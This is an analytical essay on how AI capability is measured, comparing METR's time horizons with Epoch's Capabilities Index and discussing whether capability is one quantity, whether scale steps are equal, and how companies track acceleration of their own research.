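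A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold for the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for the period since 2019. As a rough check, the longest horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. That is somewhat slower than the fitted rate, but the estimate is crude because it uses only two points, from different sets of tasks.

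The 27-hour figure is much less certain than the rapid growth. Tasks longer than a day are expensive to time, and people vary greatly in how long they take to finish them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can handle three days of work rather than one.

### Errors in the human times

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous researcher ErnestScribbler (2026), points out that METR treats the time each task takes people as exactly known, even when only a few people tried it or nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR's average also leaves out people's failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

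The largest effect came from assuming that all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is stable because a constant error cancels out. If three successive models have measured horizons of one, two and four hours, and the correct figures are all 2.3 times higher, the horizon still doubles each time. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. METR might, for example, have found more skilled people for its harder tasks. If a task that appears to be ten times as long as another would really be 15 times as long for the same person, horizons would be growing faster than METR calculates,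 and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 3.1. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

This analysis is recent and comes from one person, who had AI write nearly all the code. But the main result makes sense mathematically, and it gives good reason to trust METR's growth rate more than any single horizon. The result covers only past growth, though. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four different trends fit METR's earlier data equally well but predict very different futures.

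### Comparing the index and the time horizon

The ECI covers more ground than the time horizon, but in less meaningful units:

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scores on dozens of benchmarks | Attempts at individual tasks |
| Main subjects | Mathematics, science, programming, reasoning and others | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity |
| Unit | Points fixed by two chosen models | Human working time |
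| Who runs the tests | Epoch, developers and other groups | METR |
| Cost of adding a model | Low if scores already exist | At least a week or two of work |

METR's narrower range matters because horizons differ widely between subjects. METR has found similar exponential growth in other subjects, but expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon on software tasks could therefore have a horizon of minutes on some other kind of work. On the other hand, METR controls how it runs the models, while the outside scores in Epoch's data come from evaluators who used different prompts, tools and budgets.

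Capability estimated from many benchmarks agrees fairly well with the time horizon. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Some agreement is inevitable because newer models tend to score higher on almost everything. But that is also true of the single benchmarks, so combining them does seem to remove some of their noise.

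Liu and colleagues found a similar link across individual tasks when they estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI models' successes and failures alone. These estimates accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the time humans took, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time. They used this relation to estimate time horizons from benchmarks that had no human times, and got a doubling time of about six months. Their result is not entirely independent of METR's, because they used METR's human times to calibrate the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that the relation is not a straight line throughout.

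ECI points also don't convert to time horizons at a fixed rate. When Epoch launched the ECI, the time horizon roughly doubled with every five-point gain. By that rule, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 should have raised the horizon from 138 minutes to about 64 hours, well over twice the longest that METR reports for a public model. METR's longest horizon may belong to a different model, and the original rule was based on different tasks from the new ones. Even so, conversions from ECI points to working hours are still likely to have large errors.

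Unlike a single benchmark, both measures can track progress across generations of models after individual tests saturate, and they put strong and weak models on one scale. But they have the same weaknesses as the tests they are built from, which mostly pose well-defined problems with answers a computer can check. Developers have concentrated on such problems because automatic checking makes them easy to use in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

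Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch also tested six leading models on real tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

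## Whether capability is one quantity or several, and what predicts untested work

A single number such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* works best if capability is one quantity, so that a model with a higher score tends to be better at everything. Biologists who tried to carefully define complexity split it into several quantities, which need not rise together.

### Four types of complexity

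In his 1996 review of trends among animals, McShea separates an organism's parts from the interactions among them. He also separates the variety found at one level from the number of levels. Combining these distinctions gives four types of complexity:

| | Variety at one level | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Different kinds of parts | Parts nested within wholes |
| Interactions | Different kinds of interaction | Steps in a chain of command |

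In an army's chain of command, a general's broad orders cause officers lower down to give more specific ones. McShea thinks an animal's development is partly organised in the same way.

The four types are independent by definition. A heart and a liver are each one part, but the heart has essentially one major interaction and the liver has many. A trilobite, an extinct segmented sea animal, might have fewer kinds of parts than a human but more interactions among them, just as a balloon can be larger than a cannonball in volume but smaller in mass. McShea therefore thinks nobody can say, even in principle, whether the trilobite or the human is more complex overall.

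McShea reviewed the evidence and found good support for a trend across animals as a whole in only one of the four types of complexity, and only early in the Phanerozoic. For the other three, biologists had documented trends in just a few groups of animals. Someone who merged all four types into one index could easily have reported a general rise in complexity that the evidence did not support.

McShea notes that different parts can have a simple arrangement, as when people in a parade all wear different costumes but march in regular rows, but sets this distinction aside. Tim Rock and Matthew Wills include arrangement in *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, which plots each organism on three axes: how many parts it has, how much the parts differ, and how irregular the differences are. For example, the sequences ABABABABCD and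 ABDCBDAABD both have ten letters of the same four kinds, but the first is more regular, so it can be reproduced from a shorter description ("AB four times, then C and D").

Rock and Wills apply the method to the body segments of trilobites and to the different kinds of workers in ant colonies. Two organisms in such a space can be complex in different ways without either being more complex than the other. Mammal skeletons, for instance, have evolved mainly as existing bones became less alike, while brains differ mainly in how many cells they have and how those cells connect. Rock and Wills argue that no single index could describe both patterns faithfully. Researchers can add other axes, as long as each is independent of the rest both by definition and in the data.

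For AI, the important question is whether different abilities vary independently in the data. McShea accepts that his four types of complexity might rise together in practice, as volume and mass often do. Programming and medical knowledge are different abilities, but if they nearly always rose together across AI models, one number could still summarise both. The work in biology is therefore a good reason to check whether a single index is adequate, but it can't show that the index is inadequate.

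### A general factor in AI models

Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. When factor analysis points to one hidden quantity that affects all the tests, psychologists call that quantity a general factor.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in 591 language models that had taken 12 tests. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the average correlation between the tests was 0.73. If every pair of tests had exactly that correlation, a single component would account for about 75% of the variation in scores, since (1 + 11 × 0.73)/12 ≈ 0.75. This is strong evidence that one number can summarise those models' results on those tests.

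Correlations between AI models' scores on different tests are weak evidence that the tests draw on one underlying ability. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Scores on different tests can similarly rise together because newer models have usually had more computing power and better data, and their developers have usually tried to improve programming, mathematics and general knowledge at the same time. If 12 tests measured abilities that were unrelated among models released at the same time, but release date accounted for half of the variation in each score, any two tests would have a correlation of 0.5, and a single component would account for 54% of the total variation.

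Models also resemble each other because most are transformers and learn from much the same text, and because developers often make several versions from one original model. A sample of 591 models may therefore contain far fewer than 591 independent cases.

Some studies have tried to remove the effect of these shared causes. The factor Ilić and Gignac found had a correlation of about 0.6 with the number of parameters, so size seems to explain part of it. On a different leaderboard, Ryan Kearns subtracted the improvement that a model's scale would predict, and Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Other things the models have in common could explain the remaining correlation. If developers began to train models for narrower purposes, the general factor might weaken even though the abilities had not changed.

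### Evidence for more than one dimension

Epoch has found a second component in its benchmark data, a pattern in the scores that remains after the main one is accounted for. Epoch nicknamed it "Claudiness" because it distinguishes Claude models from others with similar overall scores. This fits the ECI's prediction errors, since Claude models do better than predicted on software engineering and worse on images.

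Including people makes it much harder to use one scale. Most people solve almost all of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite. In the ECI's equation, a score above 50% means the test-taker's capability is higher than the benchmark's difficulty. People's scores therefore require GPQA to be harder than ARC-AGI, but these models' scores require the reverse, so one scale can't fit both.

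A Bayesian version of the index from late summer 2026 avoids this contradiction by estimating four abilities for each test-taker. It covers nine groups of people as well as AI models, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on the four abilities in different proportions, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The abilities correspond roughly to these kinds of test:

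| Ability | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on leading models |

The second row is better evidence of broad knowledge than of research ability. On one of the chemistry tests, people with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%.

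This version is much better than a single index at predicting scores left out of the calculation. Some of that advantage probably comes from including people, because a single scale cannot fit their scores. The number of abilities is far from settled. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. When the researchers first fitted the model, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities.

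Getting the runs to agree required assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new model is probably better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently. The ability behind older question-answering tests may mostly reflect when people used those tests. The result supports more than one dimension, but not these four in particular.

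### Two tests of the same benchmarks

Testing predictions is a fairer way to decide between the two positions than counting factors. Knowing a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, in addition to its overall level, should improve predictions of its performance on a new task if capability is several quantities, but not if it is one.

Zhu compared this approach with a conventional factor analysis of the same data, and the two gave different answers. The data came from a leaderboard whose operator runs all the models under the same conditions, as it stood on July 6, 2026. They covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic" ones that imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and their passing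 thresholds before starting the analysis, and reports the two hypotheses that failed.

Zhu used factor analysis to test whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct. Even random numbers produce apparent factors, so Zhu kept a factor only if it was larger than 95% of those from random data of the same shape. The largest factor had a size of 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79. The next had a size of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this rule, the 12 benchmarks measure one thing, even after Zhu removed the effect of release date.

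Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Zhu split the shared variation among three factors, and the largest held 74.5% before adjustment for date and 59.6% after. The 95% interval for this change runs from an increase of 5 percentage points to a decrease of 33, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Later models are better partly because of real progress, which the adjustment also removes.

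For the prediction test, Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict the scores on it from the other 11. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the best results for each kind of information were:

| Information used | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| Average of the other scores | 77% |
| All three factors | 81% |
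| All three factors, release date and other details | 80% |

The first factor probably predicts poorly on its own because the method spreads the models' shared strength across all three factors, so the average score is the fairer single index. The three factors together predict slightly better than the average, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) for scores scaled to a variance of 1. The reduction was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, so near-duplicates do not explain it.

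However, the result depends on the prediction method. The three factors did better than the single index in linear models, which were the most accurate, but worse in the less accurate models built from decision trees. The three factors also helped predict the eight benchmarks unrelated to paid work, so the improvement is not evidence that paid work needs a special ability.

The two tests disagree mainly because they differ in how large a second dimension must be to count. With only 96 cases, a second dimension has to be fairly large to stand out from random noise, but a much smaller one can still improve a prediction. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the threshold used. Earlier studies that Zhu cites found three factors in one set of models and eight in another, and Zhu attributes some of this difference to the rules for deciding which factors to keep.

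Several dimensions seem to exist, but on these benchmarks the extra ones add little. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' 18 ability ratings predicted success on new benchmarks only slightly better than a single difficulty rating. Neither study went far beyond ordinary benchmarks. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the predictors still included the other three. Holding out all four would have been a harder test, and predicting performance on real work that nobody has turned into a benchmark would be harder still.

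### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update included some tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, however, Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

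METR (2026) found a similar contrast in a June progress report. One of its benchmarks, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the original code. Agents could complete tasks on it that would take people weeks, but they were significantly weaker on open-ended challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or understanding how an opponent would behave.

The ranking of people and models therefore reverses between coding and judgement, as it does between GPQA and ARC-AGI. If the pattern holds up, no single scale can describe both people and models. But METR used only a few judgement tasks, and its result for evaluation design is hard to interpret without knowing how many human-written designs the same staff would have found useful. Models are also improving on the tasks that are hard to score.

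The way developers train models may explain the contrast. Reinforcement learning suits coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to become clear, as when a researcher chooses what to work on next. If training is the cause, abilities that rose together when models mainly learned to predict text could improve at different rates as developers train models more on tasks that can be checked automatically. A general factor found in older models would then describe newer ones poorly.

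### Time horizons on internal work

OpenAI and Google have also measured how AI agents perform on the companies' own internal work, which is closer to what most people want to predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

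OpenAI published a second report with the same main title in November. Its subtitle, *The jagged frontier*, refers to how uneven the agents' performance remains. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents were by then completing 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon of between two and three hours. The longest horizon METR has reported for a public model is about ten times that.

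The gap looks larger at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Naam uses ECI scores to estimate that METR would have measured 26.7 hours for the leading model on September 1. That is 133 times Naam's figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure for Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

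The estimate of 26.7 hours is probably much too high. METR's own November figure of up to 27 hours is for a 50% chance of success. On the chess-style curve, an agent with that horizon would have an 80% horizon of less than seven hours, and a flatter curve would make it even shorter. Naam also makes a better comparison, using the ECI scores of the same models that each company measured. This gives ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which are still very large.

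Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in measurement. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's testers much longer. Researchers may also ask for things that turn out to be impossible. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent that otherwise follows the chess-style curve has its 50% horizon cut by a fifth and its 80% horizon cut by half. Impossible requests could help explain why the gap is so much wider at 80%.

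Other differences make the internal figures look better than they should. OpenAI's September analysis counted tasks as successful even when a person had stepped in to help, and it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, among which tasks that need judgement are probably more common. Google's other findings also suggest that agents still need a lot of help. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of Google's models, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. Parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

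METR's 27 hours are therefore not equivalent to 27 hours of ordinary research work. But the gap doesn't show that capability has several dimensions. Internal tasks may be harder than test tasks that take people equally long, in which case the same models would still do better on both. Better evidence would be one model doing better on the tests and another doing better on the internal work. OpenAI and Google each measured agents on their own tasks, so their results don't provide that comparison.

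### Using one number to rank models

A defender of the single index can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the index is for ranking models, not for predicting how well they will do a particular job. Zhu's results support this. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in scores on an economic benchmark. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the model with the higher average will also do better on that benchmark in about 84% of randomly chosen pairs. Using three factors instead of the average would raise that figure to only about 86%.

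Ranking is harder when the models are similar in age. Release date and scale alone predicted 46% of the variation, so part of the index's success comes from placing newer models above older ones. Between two models of the same age and scale, the better one would have the higher index score about 77% of the time, assuming that age and scale add nothing to what the index already captures. If their scores were almost equal, the index would predict the better model little more often than chance. Buyers usually choose between recent models with similar scores, which is a good reason to publish results for each benchmark as well as the overall score.

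OpenAI's internal results also give the defender some support. Success on researchers' tasks rose during 2026, as the rise in benchmark scores would suggest, even though the agents could handle only much shorter tasks than the tests implied. Better tools and more experienced users may have contributed to the improvement in success. Rock and Wills similarly accept that a single index of biological complexity can be useful for some purposes.

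A single number is therefore a reasonable way to track the overall progress of similar AI models or to judge roughly which companies are ahead, but a poor way to compare models with people, because their strengths are so different. An employer who wants to know whether a model can do a particular job still has to test it on that job. The test would be necessary even if capability were one quantity, because the best model may not be good enough.

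## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains in capability

An evaluator can rank models knowing only that a higher score means a more capable model. Judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down also requires comparing the sizes of gains made at different times, which makes sense only on an interval scale, where equal steps are equal gains in capability.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30 on some index. Progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to accelerate. Taking square roots gives about 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and progress seems to slow down. All three versions put the models in the same order, so if the scores show only which model is better, we have no reason to prefer one version to another.

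The same point holds for any measure. If capability *c* changes over time and an index reports *y* = *g*(*c*), where *g* always rises with *c*, then the acceleration of the index is

*y*″ = *g*′(*c*) × *c*″ + *g*″(*c*) × (*c*′)²

The first term reflects real acceleration in capability, and the second reflects the curvature of the scale. If capability grows at a constant rate, *c*″ is zero, and any acceleration in the index comes from the scale.

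### Two pictures of the same years

On Epoch's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) scores 174. Scores rose about 1.5 points a month between the first two models and 1.6 between the last two, which is close to a straight line.

Time horizons, by contrast, have grown roughly exponentially over the same years. Epoch's original rough rule was that the horizon doubles with every five points. Under that rule, a model that started with a ten-minute horizon and gained 20 points in four equal steps would add 10, 20, 40 and then 80 minutes to its horizon.

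Gregory Lewis, a critic of both measures, argued in August 2026 that the two graphs are essentially the same graph on different axes. Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed and got a graph much like that of the logarithm of the horizon, with each extra six percentage points matching about one doubling of the horizon. METR gives its models nearly the same tasks, so the number a model completes almost determines its fitted ability, and in METR's formula that ability is the logarithm of the horizon. If a model went from completing 50% of the tasks to 80%, its horizon would therefore double about five times, becoming about 32 times as long.

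### How a curve sets the intervals

The ECI's intervals come from the logistic curve that Epoch uses to connect capability with scores. On that curve, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are equal gains. Other S-shaped curves can also fit benchmark scores well, but they space the same scores differently. This table gives the size of each gain relative to the first:

| Assumed curve | 50% to 73% | 73% to 88% | 88% to 95% |
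|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal distribution | 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Approaches 100% quickly, 1 − exp(−e^*x*) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Approaches 100% slowly, exp(−e^(−*x*)) | 1 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

If models made one of these gains each year, their progress would be steady, slowing or accelerating, depending on the curve.

Lewis considers this the smaller problem. A different curve would change the gaps between particular models, but probably not the broad shape of the trend. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank gives a similar graph, because scores and ranks correlate at about 0.97.

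Ranks are a bad measure of progress. If a developer released one large improvement as 100 small ones, its best model would climb 100 places instead of one. Lewis thinks the ECI has a related weakness, because people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, scores on the newest tests could keep rising as fast as ever even while models improved more and more slowly.

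Epoch's equation includes a slope for each benchmark partly to correct for such differences. But the correction relies on every benchmark's curve having the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Mokken scaling, a method from psychology, drops that assumption but gives only a ranking. Linking school exams for different ages raises a similar difficulty. Depending on the method, the gaps between children can seem to widen or shrink as the children get older.

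Evaluators could instead use only benchmarks with the same slope. A one-unit gain in ability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test. This would give a proper interval scale for those odds, but not for the ability behind the answers. A student who gets six questions out of ten right has odds of 3 to 2, and one who gets four right has odds of 2 to 3. The first student's odds are 2.25 times as high, but few teachers would call that student 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

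### Whether minutes are a better unit

Equal increases in time horizon aren't necessarily equal gains in capability, even though minutes seem to avoid these problems by having a true zero and a fixed length. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

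Adding a constant or measuring in hours would not change this, because neither affects the relative sizes of the gaps. Taking logarithms does affect them, and makes the upgrade a gain of about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and its gain in the 80% horizon was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress. But Lewis finds the same oddity at both success rates between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose estimates are more precise. The oddity will appear whenever a horizon more than doubles from one model to the next.

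Lewis's explanation is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them. In symbols,

*t* ≈ 10^(*d* − *a*)

where *t* is the time, *d* is the difficulty of the task and *a* is the person's ability. Four tasks of steadily rising difficulty might then take someone one minute, ten minutes, 100 minutes and 1,000 minutes. An AI system that mastered one more level of difficulty each year would have a horizon that grew tenfold each year, even though its progress through the levels was constant.

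Research on human testing gives this some support. The times people take to answer questions tend to follow a lognormal distribution, and differences in ability act roughly as multipliers on those times. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers at tasks taken from its code.

This does not prove that the logarithm is the right scale. An employer who pays by the hour may care about hours, and for that employer the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 could have been worth more than all the earlier gains combined. But someone who treats hours as a measure of general ability should also accept that a mathematics graduate is many thousands of times better at mathematics than a child learning multiplication. Lewis acknowledges that the choice of scale is partly a matter of interpretation.

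Even on a logarithmic scale, the size of a gain in the horizon depends on the version of the task set. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the older and newer versions. When the horizon doubled on the older version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the newer one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6).

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested directly whether equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In their main model, the log-odds that a system succeeds are

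*α* − *βθ*

where *α* depends on the system's ability, *θ* is the difficulty of the task for AI, and *β* is the same for all systems and tasks. Average difficulty depends on human time through a function, *f*(log₂ *t*). METR's method in effect assumes that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian allowed it to be any smooth curve that does not fall as tasks get longer, and let individual tasks and groups of related tasks be harder or easier than the curve predicts.

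The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks in METR's set were, on average, barely harder for the AI systems than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's logarithmic chart. When the horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15, the chance of success changes little on tasks of any length.

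To check that they had not just fitted noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out about a fifth of the task groups and predicted the results on those groups. Their model did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too uncertain to be convincing.

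Another of their results is more favourable to METR. They rescaled the systems' estimated abilities, *α*, and compared them with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale. The two were almost identical (*R*² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems a good guide to ability as their model defines it, even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's horizons, but they see no reason to expect the line to stay straight for longer tasks. This matters for the horizons of up to 27 hours reported by Kinniment and colleagues, which are near the end of the range METR has measured and come from a newer set of tasks. Another flat stretch there would make progress look faster than it was, and a steep one would hide progress.

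The reanalysis shows that, even if evaluators accept a logistic curve, doubling the time a task takes humans does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. It cannot establish a true unit of capability, because its scale of difficulty also depends on that curve.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The shape of the scale matters most when someone claims that the trend has changed. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and compared their predictions for the next six months.

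The ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line worked best.

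Epoch suggests that WeirdML may be different because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Lewis suspects that both the models and the tests changed. On average, the ECI's benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, and about twice as steep when Lewis removes a constraint that holds the slopes down. Many of the new benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, so adding them may have tilted the index towards those strengths. WeirdML is a single test with a fairly shallow slope, so if Lewis is right, it should show no acceleration.

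METR's task set also joins two kinds of task. The shortest quarter are mostly single actions, and most of the others are longer pieces of work. Time horizons started to grow faster at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because every step has to go right. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on single steps rises by 5 points, but its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. The same distortion could therefore affect both the ECI and the time horizon, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

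Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The steeper slopes could also come from a real acceleration limited to certain subjects, which is close to Epoch's own view. If models began to improve faster at reasoning than at other things, their scores on reasoning tests would climb steeply compared with their overall capability.

Nguyen and Fithian's results don't settle the matter. The abilities they estimate match METR's logarithmic trend almost exactly, so any bend in that trend should also appear in the abilities, and the flat stretch cannot explain the bend away. But their statistical model gives every task the same slope, so it can't show whether longer tasks separate AI models more sharply.

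Researchers could test Lewis's explanation by refitting METR's data with one slope for single actions and another for longer tasks. If the bend disappeared, Lewis would probably be right about METR's measure. For the ECI, they could run models from before and after 2024 on one fixed set of tests that vary widely in difficulty and cover plenty of subjects besides mathematics and programming. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference between the scales of two versions of a test would take about 23 to 31 systems measured on both. The comparisons Costa examined used six and seven systems.

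A sharp change in the trend would also help show that the change is real, because a smooth change of scale can bend a straight line but cannot put a corner in it. If unrelated tests with no joins in them all showed a corner at the same date, a real change would be the most likely explanation. Epoch's data do not yet show this, because several smooth curves predicted individual measures about as well as the two straight lines did.

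### Company indices and the pace of research

Anthropic and Google DeepMind use indices of this kind to judge whether their progress is speeding up. Anthropic (2026) included an internal version of the ECI in its April system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to a page of notes on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

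To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. According to *Overview*, a summary of the system card, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the first line ended. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by its human researchers rather than to AI. In its later assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, the company put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months of extra progress at that rate.

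Some of Anthropic's claims require only that a scale rank models in the right order. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. That could be true even if equal steps on the scale are not equal gains in capability.

Anthropic's warning threshold is more demanding. Its August risk report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, defines the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic was less confident than before that it had stayed below this threshold.

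A doubling on one scale may not be a doubling on another. Suppose an index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next. If the time horizon doubles every five points, a one-hour horizon grows to 4 hours and then to 64, so the second year's gain in hours is 20 times the first year's. If each point instead adds 3% less capability than the one before, the second year's gain is only about 1.3 times the first year's. With the same models, Anthropic could cross its threshold in one of these cases and stay well below it in the other.

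The choice of models and tests also affects how much progress is measured. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, describes an unreleased model that was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress, but made a big jump on a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic had not given it much training in general skills. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to the 1.9 times in METR's main analysis.

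Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the above-trend score of its model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

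These statements can both be true. AI may be making up for research problems that are getting harder, which would leave the overall pace unchanged. The index may also understate recent gains. A steady line on the index is consistent with either explanation. Google's line and Anthropic's bend are not directly comparable because the companies use different scales.

### What happened with temperature

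Early thermometer makers had much the same problem. They could mark the points at which water froze and boiled, then divide the distance between them into equal steps. But mercury and alcohol do not expand in quite the same way, so two thermometers that agreed at both marks could disagree in between. Nobody could find out which liquid expanded more evenly without already having a reliable thermometer.

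Scientists resolved this circularity by improving their instruments and theories together. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale based on the theory of heat engines, which did not depend on how any particular liquid behaved. Lewis hopes that research on AI might eventually do something similar. AI models do not get tired, and experimenters can reset them and repeat a test as often as needed. Language models' error in predicting text also falls in a regular way as developers add computing power, which might provide a basis for a theory.

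Prediction error would not be a suitable unit of capability by itself, even though it has a natural zero. Reaction time also has a natural zero and is weakly related to intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent. AI evaluation also starts from a worse position than thermometry did. Thermometers filled with different liquids gave nearly the same scale, while the ECI and the time horizon give trends of completely different shapes. Evaluators also have no equivalent of the freezing point of water, a mark that stays the same however good the models become.

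Another reply is that nobody needs a unit of general capability, because most practical questions have their own units. Someone who wants to know whether AI is making cyberattacks worse can count incidents or check insurance prices. Someone worried about jobs can follow unemployment, and a doubling of unemployment is serious whatever has happened to the ECI. Lewis thinks economic measures are probably the least bad summary for the public, although they also depend on how quickly companies adopt AI and on other economic conditions.

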